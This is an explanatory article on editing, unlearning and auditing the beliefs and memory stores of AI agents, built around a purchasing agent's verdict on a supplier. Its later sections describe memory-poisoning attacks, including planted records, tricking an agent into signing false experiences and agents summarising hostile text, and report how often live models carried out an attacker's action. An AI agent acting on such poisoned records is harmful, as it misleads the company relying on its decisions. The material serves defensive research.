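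A model can reject a harmful instruction in its context, and it might reject a harmful record in the same way. For an operator, this possible resistance distinguishes editing records from editing weights, because a weight edit changes the model that would do the rejecting.

Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. The edit changed the model's moral accuracy (how often its answers match the accepted ones) well beyond the edit's target, and ROME and FT-M generally had larger effects than in-context editing. Accuracy changed most on questions about justice and virtue and least on questions about duties.

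Some of this spread may have little to do with morality. Many test questions share the same format, so an edit that makes the model say "acceptable" on one could make it more likely to say it on the others. The ROME formula predicts this spread whenever questions produce similar keys. But the result could be just as harmful to a company whatever the cause.

Ordinary tests might miss the change. In the extended version of the paper, Llama 3 8B scored almost the same before and after editing on two tests of general knowledge and two of reasoning. With ROME, for example, its score on yes-or-no questions went from 62.2% to 61.8% after harmful edits and 61.0% after helpful ones. Its score on school mathematics was above 99% throughout, which is surprisingly high for such a small model and raises doubts about the marking. An operator who edits a model's attitude towards one supplier would need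 to test its attitude towards others, since general tests might not show whether that had changed too.

The "agents" in these experiments described in text what they would do. They had no tools or real tasks, so the results don't establish that an edited agent would act on its new answers.

### Keeping edits beside frozen weights

If changing shared weights spreads an edit too widely, a developer can leave them unchanged and store the edits separately. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, a system that works this way. A cache stores each edit as text, and a classifier judges whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using the text of the edit. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

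SERAC can edit opinions as well as facts. In one example, a dialogue model that used to answer "i love bananas!" says after the edit that it doesn't like them. SERAC's cache is similar to a memory store, and its classifier functions like a scope tag, except that it has to learn the boundaries of each edit's scope from examples. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) describes this as SERAC's main drawback, because both the classifier and the second model need large sets of example edits.

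MEMOIR (2025) stores edits as numbers instead of text. It adds a second matrix $W_m$, initially all zeros, beside one layer's original matrix $W_0$. Each edit changes only some columns of $W_m$. To choose them, MEMOIR finds the largest activations for the edited question and passes their positions through a fixed shuffle, which spreads the edits across the matrix. For Llama 3, it selects 4,096 of 14,336 columns. Similar questions produce similar selections, so the selection also works as a fingerprint of the question.

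When a new question arrives, MEMOIR compares its fingerprint with those of all stored edits. The layer's output is then

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} W_0 a + W_m(m \odot a) & \text{if the overlap with the closest edit is at least } \tau \\ W_0 a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the layer's input, and $m$, a list of ones and zeros, is the fingerprint of the closest edit. The sign $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so only the columns of $W_m$ where $m$ has a one contribute. The threshold $\tau$ sets how similar a question must be to a stored edit for that edit to apply. If no stored edit is close enough, the layer behaves exactly as it did before any editing.

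This check accounts for much of MEMOIR's advantage. When Wang and colleagues removed it, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.68, and generalisation from 0.85 to 0.77. GRACE, which stores corrections in an external list, matches questions too strictly. After 1,000 edits, a model edited with GRACE answered every edited question correctly but only 37% of the reworded ones. A memory store has much the same problem when a search fails to connect a request for "urgent components" with a record about Supplier B.

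MEMOIR's tests covered facts, and its design may not suit attitudes. The purchasing agent's wariness could affect a quote comparison, an email and a monthly report, even if none of them resembles the question the developer edited.

### Which other beliefs should change?

All these methods assume that someone can say what a correct edit looks like. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers often can't. They list 12 open problems in three groups: how to define the task, how to build tests for it, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all. They judge edits against a rational agent that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability.

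The case of Supplier B shows the difficulty. Suppose that a fifth of all suppliers are unreliable, that unreliable suppliers deliver late half the time, and that reliable ones do so a tenth of the time. These figures are invented. After two late deliveries, the probability that B is unreliable is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^2}{0.2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.86$$

If the company caused the May delay, that delivery provides no evidence about B, and the probability falls to

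$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.56$$

So a correct edit to the cause of the delay should weaken the verdict without reversing it. But ROME receives only a sentence and a new ending, not the three assumptions behind the calculation, and different assumptions would change the right answer. Asking the model for its own assumptions may not help if its answers are already inconsistent.

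The objection goes further if a model isn't like a rational agent. Hase and colleagues ask whether some models are closer to databases, or to simulators that can play many agents with different beliefs. When one database entry is corrected, the others needn't change, and the same is true of simulated characters. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, from ICLR Blogposts, argues that a network produces a fact anew through many overlapping calculations rather than storing it as a separate entry, so every edit changes a region of the network's behaviour.

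For simple facts, developers can test a model edit without a complete theory of belief. They specify which answers should change and which should stay the same, then measure both using reliability, generalisation and locality. This is reasonable for the location of a company's headquarters, because almost everyone agrees on what follows from a move. It is less convincing for attitudes, because two competent buyers could disagree about how much an explanation for one delay should improve their opinion of B.

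Hase and colleagues propose testing model editing in artificial settings where researchers can calculate what an ideal agent would believe. This gives a clear standard, but success there wouldn't settle what else should change after an edit to a disputed opinion.

Editing records has this problem too. Doyle's justifications show which conclusions depended on a corrected record, but they only mark each conclusion as in or out and don't calculate that 0.86 should become 0.56. The practical advantage of records is that a person or a model can read the affected ones and judge them again.

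### How edits spread and fail

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how changing a fact in a model affects related beliefs. They had GPT-4o arrange facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific cases. They then changed facts at each level and used multiple-choice questions to check the changed fact, related facts and unrelated knowledge. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights.

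The paper describes a good update as one that minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta'; Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,L_{\text{pres}}(\theta'; Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta', \theta)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after. $Q^+$ contains questions whose answers should change, and $Q^-$ contains those whose answers should not. The three terms penalise missed changes, unwanted changes and large movements of the weights, and each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts. The formula doesn't determine which questions belong in $Q^+$. In the experiments the hierarchy did that, so the objection of Hase and colleagues applies to whoever draws up the hierarchy.

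Luo and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method that they set up to replace facts instead of erasing them. They also ran a separate test with open-ended questions and sorted the failures by type.

| Failure | AlphaEdit (%) | ReLearn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change spreads to related facts that should stay the same | 35 | 15 |
| New answer contradicts related knowledge | 30 | 12 |
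| Model follows instructions less well | 22 | 18 |
| Old fact remains | 20 | 35 |
| Performance on unrelated tasks declines | 18 | 10 |
| Model invents more | 5 | 4 |

The editing column adds up to 130%, so one case could apparently count under several headings. Editing tends to change too much, while ReLearn tends to change too little. The paper's summary says editing spreads most at the higher levels of the hierarchy, but its results section says the lower levels.

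The model contradicted itself more often as the number of training examples grew. For instance, it accepted a new answer to "Paris is the capital of" but kept the old one for "France has the capital". Smaller models learned changes quickly but lost more unrelated knowledge. Larger models needed more examples and were more stable afterwards. History was the hardest subject to change.

The size of the gains deserves some caution, because random guessing would score about 25% on the four-option target questions. With ten examples, editing brought Llama 3 8B to 25% accuracy on those questions, compared with 16.7% for fine-tuning. Editing did better elsewhere, reaching 50% to 60% in economics.

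These results support part of the objection, because a leading editing method often changes other facts even when researchers choose in advance which ones should change. But the results don't show that the task is impossible. AlphaEdit's performance after thousands of edits suggests that methods that alter shared weights may just be poorly suited to it.

### Where each edit applies

Edited weights are used to produce every answer, for every user of that copy of the model. The edit's effect may be tiny on unrelated text, but no setting switches it off for a particular task. PALETTE shows how broad the effect can be, because its edits involve the word "I", which occurs in replies on almost any subject.

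Editing a record affects the system's behavior only when the software retrieves that record, and another company using the same model sees no change. Record edits are therefore less dependable than weight edits for correcting a general habit, but much safer for correcting an opinion about one supplier.

A weight edit with broad effects isn't necessarily strong. AlphaEdit implanted facts less deeply than SDF in the tests of belief depth, and an unfavourable record in the context could outweigh a weight edit in favour of B.

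SERAC and MEMOIR (2025) fall between editing weights and editing records. Both stay attached to the model in every conversation, but an edit takes effect only when a question resembles it closely enough, so they can miss a relevant question, as a record search can. A buyer who wanted to correct one verdict would gain little from either over an ordinary memory store, and using MEMOIR would also require access to the model's internal layers.

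## How does deleting a record differ from unlearning?

An operator who deletes a record can check the memory store to confirm that it's gone. Developers can't check a model's weights for an unlearned document in the same way, because training mixes the effect of each document into the same weights as everything else the model learned. So they judge unlearning by comparing the model with one trained without the document.

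### The retraining standard

The comparison model comes from repeating the training from the start without the unwanted data. In the definition that Xu and colleagues give, $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ is the part to forget, $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ is the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

$$U\big(A(D), D_f\big) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f)$$

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that unlearning would produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining. Matching a retrained model's answers to a list of test questions isn't enough to meet this definition.

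A model can fail this standard by forgetting too much. According to *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), a model that has unlearned a fact, such as where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, should be as uncertain of the answer as a model trained without that fact. If it assigns the true birthplace a far lower probability than other towns, it fails the standard, and an attacker could infer from the gap that someone tried to hide the answer.

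The standard also requires someone to identify $D_f$. If the manufacturer fine-tuned its purchasing agent on years of emails complaining about Supplier B, it can list those emails. But if the model picked up a belief from unknown web pages, it's unclear which data to leave out when training the comparison model.

Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so developers use approximations.

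### Three approximations

Ordinary training changes the weights to make the training text more likely. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the data to be forgotten. Used alone, it tends to damage the model's other abilities, so developers often add a term for data the model should keep. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, give this combined objective, known as gradient difference:

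$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L(D_f;\theta) + L(D_r;\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the answers, and $D_r$ is the data to retain. Training minimises the whole expression, raising the error on $D_f$ and lowering it on $D_r$. The first term has no lower limit because the model can always make an answer less likely, so training keeps raising the error on $D_f$ long after the answer has disappeared from the model's output.

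Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the unwanted answer, $\theta_0$ is the frozen weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO lowers each answer's probability with a strength of $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ sets how quickly the strength falls as the answer becomes less likely. At the start, $\Delta$ is 0 and the strength is 1. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has become 2.7 times less likely, $\Delta$ is about −20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value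 Lin and colleagues used, the strength is then 0.24.

A method called RMU trains the model's activations instead of its answers. When the model reads text it should forget, training moves the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed list of random numbers, so that later layers receive scrambled input. On text the model should keep, training holds the activations close to their original values. Xu and colleagues report that RMU lowered a 7-billion-weight model's scores on questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks, while largely preserving its general knowledge.

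All three methods can damage knowledge that the retained examples don't cover, and even knowledge that they do. Lin and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct one. NPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the authors to be forgotten from 49.8 to 27.0, but also lowered its score on the other authors from 50.2 to 34.4. Gradient difference kept the score on the other authors at 48.7, but lowered the score on the authors to be forgotten only to 43.5.

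### Model editing as a way to forget

A developer could also use model editing to replace the unwanted answer with an empty one. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to try to make a model answer "Unknown" to any question about a person such as Jackie Chan.

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared three editing methods with standard unlearning on a tenth of the TOFU questions. The methods were ROME; WISE, which stores edits in a separate part of the model; and in-context editing, which puts examples of the new answers in the prompt. The edits replaced the original answers with the word "dummy", an incorrect answer, or a polite evasion.

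A statistical test measured forgetting by comparing the edited Llama 2 7B model with one trained without the data. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. The table shows some of the results, along with the model's usefulness on other questions, scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Forgetting (p-value) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the data | 1 | 0.614 |
| In-context editing, incorrect answers | 0.249 | 0.473 |
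| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| WISE, incorrect answers | Below 0.001 | 0.603 |
| Gradient difference | Below 0.001 | 0.589 |
| Gradient ascent | Below 0.001 | 0.000 |

Only two combinations passed, and neither is a good substitute for unlearning. ROME ruined the model. That fits the earlier comparison, where it collapsed after 100 edits, since a tenth of TOFU is 400 questions. In-context editing did best, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the added text still gets the old answers. This makes it closer to adding a record than to unlearning. A pass also means only that the test detected no difference between the two models on one measure.

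### Forgetting the question but keeping the claim

Invented authors have few connections to anything else a model has learned. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses a more realistic target, claims from scientific papers in the training data of the open model OLMo. Some of the papers were later retracted. A typical claim is that training a multilingual model on English job titles improves its results in English but worsens them in other languages.

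The researchers had GPT-5 write eight questions about each claim. They discarded the questions that OLMo couldn't answer reliably and divided the rest into two sets. They used one set for unlearning and tested the model on both. A model that had lost the claim should do worse on both sets. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning with gradient difference.

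| Source of the claims | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 |
| Medicine | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 |
| Retracted papers | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings without removing the claim itself. The results were less clear when they swapped the sets. For retracted papers, unlearning with the second set lowered accuracy on the first from 87.9% to 54.9%. But accuracy also fell from 87.3% to 68.3% on claims from related papers, which the model was supposed to keep, so part of the drop on the first set was probably due to general damage to the model.

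The same trade-off was sharper for Llama 3 8B. With NPO and a term for retained data, its accuracy on questions about retracted claims fell to 33.1% for those used in unlearning and 12.8% for the others. Its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 64.8% to 51.1%.

The study covered only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and did not test methods like RMU. Even so, an operator who has made a model unlearn its answer to "Is Supplier B reliable?" would be unwise to assume that its answer to "Which supplier should we avoid?" has changed too.

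### Why forgotten knowledge can return

Suppressed knowledge can also come back when someone trains the model further, even on harmless data. In the basic experiment described in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tune it on data that contains none of them. The model tends to recover the facts, whereas a model retrained without them should have nothing to recover.

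The general explanation is that unlearning can change a model's outputs without removing the internal structure that produced the old ones. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation, in which the structure left by the original training survives and later training can move the model back towards it. The paper presents this as a candidate explanation and limits it to knowledge from fine-tuning, because its equations don't describe pretraining.

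A model seems more likely to recover forgotten answers when the new data shares their sentence structure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies syntax as the main hidden cause and proposes unlearning paraphrases of the data as well. Unlearning may also leave more of a fact behind if the fact was common in the training data. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), a tiny model with 20 million weights unlearned facts about people's employers until it answered fewer than 20% of direct questions correctly. On a second test of the same facts, it still scored about 20 percentage points higher when they had been common in its training data than when they had been rare.

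A fair test must give the retrained model the same further training, because any model might learn or guess something from the new data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison in its experiments on knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent networks of facts as numbers. It also reviews earlier work on language models, including a study in which training on some of the forgotten facts restored others.

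The manufacturer therefore can't assume that a successful unlearning test will still hold after further training. If it makes the agent unlearn the complaints about Supplier B and later fine-tunes it on similarly written complaints about other suppliers, the old ones could resurface. By contrast, adding records about other suppliers to a memory store can't restore a deleted record about B. The deleted information can return to the store only if it is added again from another source.

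### Backflow between weights and store

The weights are one such source. Suppose the buyer deletes the verdict "Supplier B is unreliable" but the model also learned from the old complaints. While comparing quotes, the model could write that B has a poor delivery history, and the memory software could save that sentence as a new record. Unlearning alone removes the complaints from the weights but leaves the verdict in memory, where the agent reads it before its next order. Later fine-tuning on the agent's logs could then train the verdict back into the model.

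Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this two-way leakage "backflow". Their method clears the store first and then changes the weights:

1. The software adds the identifiers of the unwanted records to a permanent blocklist, which every search consults.
2. It follows links from those records to summaries, reflections and other derived records. It marks reflections as outdated, deletes entries that no other record supports, and keeps entries that still have other support.
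3. It deletes the records and their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index once the blocklist exceeds 100 entries.
4. It trains the model to be uncertain about the forgotten material while practising the retained material.

The order matters because training with the old records still in reach could teach the model the same information again. The last step minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{random}}\big)$$

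The first term is the ordinary prediction error on retained data. The second measures how far the model's word probabilities on forgotten data are from those of a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing. $T$ flattens both sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to forgetting. In one set of tests, values of $\lambda$ below 0.5 produced almost no forgetting, while values of 3 or more reduced accuracy on other questions to 66%.

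The researchers tested the method on a medical model with 8 billion weights and a store of 2,000 records. They chose 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, for the model to forget. To see whether traces remained in the weights, they also measured how well an attacker could distinguish forgotten questions from those the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing.

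| Method | Correct on forgotten questions (%) | Correct on other questions (%) | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Store only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

In a separate test of the store, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%. In a simulated sequence of storing, asking, deleting and asking again, searches returned the records in every attempt before deletion and in none afterward.

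The combined method did best, though changing the weights accounts for most of the drop in accuracy on forgotten questions. That drop may also be too large if the goal is to match a model retrained without the 100 questions to be forgotten. The original model did about as well on questions it had never seen as on those 100, so a retrained model would probably still answer around nine in ten of them correctly from its general medical knowledge. A score of 73% suggests that the method suppressed some of that knowledge too. The method makes the model imitate one that has learned nothing, which is a different goal from imitating one trained without those 100 questions.

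The table shows that the two operations complement each other, but it doesn't measure backflow either. The direct evidence that content crosses between weights and store comes from a single case study. We still don't know how often an ordinary agent would write a forgotten fact back into its store.

Step 2 also needs care when applied to attitudes. If the buyer removes only the May delivery, the March delivery still supports the verdict on Supplier B. A rule that keeps any entry with remaining support could therefore keep the verdict, even though one late delivery doesn't justify it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), which tested requests to forget made in ordinary language, also found that deleted information could still be retrieved.

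### Recovery through tools

An agent can still look up information that has been removed from both its weights and its memory store. The purchasing agent might search the company's email archive, find the old complaints about Supplier B, and save a new summary to memory. Lin and colleagues therefore treat tools as a third channel, alongside weights and memory.

Their test, AUBench, takes models that have unlearned some of the TOFU authors and gives them a Mem0 store, a search tool covering 800 local web pages, or both. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on the forgotten authors, where lower means less recovery. The model scored 43.6 before unlearning. KL minimisation is a variant of gradient difference that keeps the model's word probabilities on retained data close to the original ones.

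| Unlearning method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

KL minimisation looked best when the researchers tested the weights alone and worst when they tested the complete agent. This is a good reason to test the whole system before choosing a method.

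However, the experiment doesn't show that the model recovered forgotten information through tools. Adding search lowered the scores on both forgotten and retained authors, and Qwen3-8B returned an empty answer to between a quarter and over half of the questions about forgotten authors. In the complete agent with KL minimisation, the model used the search tool for only 0.5% of those questions, so search can't explain the score of 36.9.

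The role of memory is uncertain too. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers, but according to a caption in their paper, the store and the web pages contain no record of the forgotten authors. If that is right, the extra text may have prompted the model to use knowledge still in its weights, or just helped it write sentences that share more words with the correct answers.

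The risk from tools doesn't depend on these results, since an agent that can search an archive can read what is in it. Blocking the agent's access to the complaints would address that risk directly. A developer can also train an agent to stop using a tool. ToolDelete, a method from Xu and colleagues, lowered a model's performance with the removed tools from 75.7 to 28.7 and barely changed its performance with the others. But such training doesn't remove anything that earlier tool calls wrote to files or messages.

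### What forgetting does to an attitude

All of these studies measure whether a model can still produce certain information, but an attitude can outlast the information that caused it. Xu and colleagues distinguish residue that someone can read from residue that influences decisions. Prompting a model for the forgotten facts detects only the readable kind.

Fine-tuning an agent on the complaints about Supplier B could teach it the details of each complaint, a general wariness of B, and perhaps a habit of asking small suppliers for guarantees. Unlearning the complaints one by one might remove the details but leave the wariness, for the same reason that unlearning one set of questions left OLMo able to answer others about the same claim. The agent would then still distrust B but be unable to say why, which would make its distrust harder to challenge.

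No experiment appears to have unlearned the information behind an attitude and then measured whether the attitude remained. The closest work, by Yao and colleagues, concerns an agent's session rather than its weights. They point out that deleting a stored record leaves intact the summaries and pending plans the agent derived from it, which can still affect what the agent does. This doesn't show that an attitude in the weights would survive unlearning in the same way.

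A direct test would need three versions of the purchasing agent: one fine-tuned on all the correspondence, one fine-tuned without the complaints, and one that had unlearned them. Researchers would give each version the same quotes from A and B, with the names swapped in half the cases, and record its orders and stated opinions. Unlearning would succeed if the third agent treated B as the second did, and fail if it stayed wary of B or became unusually generous to it.

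Unlearning also may not restore an earlier view. In an example from *RESTOR* (2024), a model trained on false information called Nelson Mandela a musician. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it called him a writer, which the test also marked wrong. It also gave his birthplace as Johannesburg, although the corrupted model had correctly answered Mvezo. This example concerns facts, but an attitude could similarly shift to one that neither the old data nor the remaining data supports.

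Even perfect unlearning might not give the agent the attitude the buyer wants. Under the retraining standard, the agent should treat Supplier B as if it had never seen the complaints, including the justified ones. But the buyer wants the agent to know about the delays and who caused them. For that purpose, the better comparison is an agent trained on the corrected correspondence, and unlearning alone can't supply the correction.

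## Who can see what was changed, and can it be undone?

If someone edits the stored verdict "Supplier B is unreliable", an auditor with both versions can compare them and see exactly which words or tags differ. An auditor with two versions of a model's weights can also compute the exact difference, but it consists of billions of small, unlabelled numbers. To find out what the change means, the auditor has to test the model's behaviour or measure its activations.

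### Five layers of an agent

*Layered Mutability* divides the changeable parts of an agent into five layers and rates how well people can inspect and control each one. The last column is a score for how hard each layer is to govern.

| Layer | How visible changes are | Main means of control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Indirectly, through behaviour | External evaluation | 0.07 |
| Later training in desired behaviour | Indirectly, through behaviour | Safety tests of the model | 0.08 |
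| Self-description | Highly visible | Compare, approve or revert the text | 0.02 |
| Memory | Partly visible | Read the records and review which ones stand out | 0.61 |
| Weight changes while in use | Barely visible | Checkpoints, behavioural tests, outside approval | 0.90 |

The score comes from four ratings between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects later behaviour, $r$ is how easily someone can reverse a change, and $o$ is how easily someone can observe it. For memory, this gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.6 ≈ 0.61.

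The paper's single author chose the ratings as illustrations and doesn't claim to have measured them. Small changes in the ratings can change the scores a lot. If an operator kept good backups, raising reversibility to 0.9 for both memory and weights, their scores would fall to about 0.09 and 0.10, and the large gap between them would nearly disappear.

More usefully, the paper points out that a reviewer can read every record without knowing how strongly each one will affect later decisions. In MEMDRIFT, a note about a user's habit of skimming novels changed how an agent checked a product catalogue, which nobody reading the note would expect. A log of what entered the context helps only partly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes influence from support, because a false record can cause an action without being evidence for it. An operator could measure a record's influence by rerunning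 past decisions several times with and without it.

### What a signed record contains

*MemLineage* shows what a record needs for an auditor to trace it. The table fills in the paper's main fields for the verdict on Supplier B, using invented values.

| Field | Value | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The purchasing agent | Whose key should match the signature |
| Source fingerprint | Code computed from the warehouse log | Whether a file is the original source |
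| Context fingerprint | Code computed from the text the agent had read | Whether a saved copy of that text is genuine |
| Trust level | 0 (trusted) | How the system classified the record |
| Parents and weights | March record, 0.9; May record, 0.8 | Which records the verdict rests on, and how much |
| Time | 21 May, 14:05 | When the agent wrote it |
| Signature | Code computed from all the other fields | Whether any field has changed since |

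A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if the data changes. It can confirm that a file is the original but can't recreate a lost one, so the operator still has to keep the warehouse log.

The software signs the record with the writer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone has changed the text or a tag, the check fails and the software drops the record before the agent reads it.

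The software also adds a fingerprint of each record's identifier and signature to an append-only log. It combines these fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one value remains. Removing or altering an old entry would change that value, so an auditor who had saved an earlier copy of the value could detect the tampering.

A valid signature proves that someone with the writer's key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the record is true or that its list of parents is complete. For example, the agent could validly sign its flawed verdict on Supplier B.

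### Following trust from one record to the next

MemLineage uses the parent weights to pass distrust on to derived records. A record $c$ with parents $p$ gets the trust level

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

where $w(p,c)$ is the weight of the link, and the bracket counts as 1 if that weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and as 0 otherwise. Higher levels mean less trust. Suppose the agent reads on Supplier A's website that B is close to bankruptcy and writes "B may be unable to deliver". The website has level 3, for external material. If the link has a weight of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, the new record also gets level 3, even if its other parents are trusted.

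When the agent then proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the records that the action relies on. It can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace a suspicious value with one from a trusted source.

The researchers compared this system with signatures alone in three scripted attacks. In the first, an unregistered writer plants a record. In the second, an attacker gets the agent to sign and save a false "experience". In the third, the agent reads a harmful text and writes its own summary of it.

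| Defence | Unregistered writer | False experience | Agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These tests used no language model, so they show only that the mechanism works in prepared cases. The differences were smaller with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model did so, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini. A third model, GPT-5.2, never carried out the action, even without a defence.

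MemLineage can block an attack and still leave the user's task unfinished. In six banking tests with an agent set up to trust what its tools returned, MemLineage stopped an attack that otherwise succeeded every time. But the agent completed only two of the six tasks when MemLineage just refused the payments, and four when it could substitute details from a trusted bill. The researchers had labelled the bills as trusted themselves, and a real company would have to arrange that labelling.

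The cryptography takes little time. Writing a record took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved records took 0.7 milliseconds, while a call to a large model typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. These figures exclude estimating the parent weights with a second model, which adds a model call for every record written. Giving every record in the context a weight of 1 avoids this extra call.

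Large stores may also need more efficient code. Producing a proof that a record is in the log took 18 times as long with 256 entries as with 16. At that rate, producing a proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second, though it should take only one extra step each time a log of this type doubles in size.

### How summaries lose their sources

Such record-keeping is most likely to fail when records are summarized. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can score well on recall tests while omitting the source attributions needed for an audit. A summary that combines records with different scopes may also apply more widely than any of the originals did.

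MemLineage reproduced the loss of a source in a simple workflow. An agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the summary had a valid signature and a "trusted" label but no link to the vendor's document. With MemLineage, the summary kept that link and the external label.

But links can weaken as an agent summarises its own summaries. The researchers modelled a judge whose estimated weights fall with each step $k$:

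$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the software keeps the external label after three steps, when the weight is 0.44, but not after five, when it is 0.22. It then finds no strong parent and labels the record trusted by default. After several rounds of monthly summaries, a rumour from Supplier A's website could look as reliable as the warehouse log.

The same default applies if the software has no information about a parent. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on records without parents. In the researchers' analysis, this closes the gap but also blocks a legitimate instruction that the user saved directly, since it has no parents either.

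### Keeping a history and erasing it

A history is most useful to an auditor if nobody can remove anything from it, but a person may have a right to have their data erased. When a record is deleted, MemLineage adds a marker, called a tombstone, that identifies the record and the reason for deleting it. The original log entry stays, so nobody can delete a record without leaving a trace.

Because the log holds fingerprints instead of text, an operator could in principle erase the text and keep the log. An auditor could then confirm that a record existed and that someone deleted it, but not what it contained. However, a fingerprint can sometimes reveal the erased text. If the text was a four-digit door code, anyone with its fingerprint could compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 possible codes and find the match.

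Other designs keep a full history, which is harder to reconcile with erasure. Ding and colleagues note that an operator can replay earlier states from an append-only event log, but that removing old events breaks the provenance of anything derived from them. Ameur and colleagues encrypt the text and destroy its key, which makes the contents unreadable but preserves the order of events. With this method, the operator must decide in advance which details, such as the date and the writer's name, may stay readable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists privacy-preserving auditing as an open problem in the field.

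The company usually doesn't need to erase anything to handle the dispute about Supplier B. It can keep the old verdict out of the agent's context but available to auditors, so they can see why the agent once avoided B. If the verdict also names a warehouse worker who caused a delay, the company may have to remove that part of the history.

### Who can write to the store

Anyone who can write records or tags can change an agent's attitudes. An employee who prefers Supplier A could raise the importance assigned to Supplier B's late deliveries without changing the text of any record. An outsider may not need access to the store if the agent reads the outsider's website and saves a summary.

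*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents with tools and lasting memory. It defines memory poisoning as corrupting stored information so that it affects later behaviour. It found many studies of attacks but little work on protecting the integrity of memory or withdrawing permissions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* similarly found few systems that report tamper-evident records of what an agent did.

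Signatures identify the employee only if each person has their own key. If the software signs every change with a shared key, the history shows that an authorised program made the edit, but not who asked for it. Permission to change tags should have the same protection as permission to change text, because a tag can determine whether the agent reads a record.

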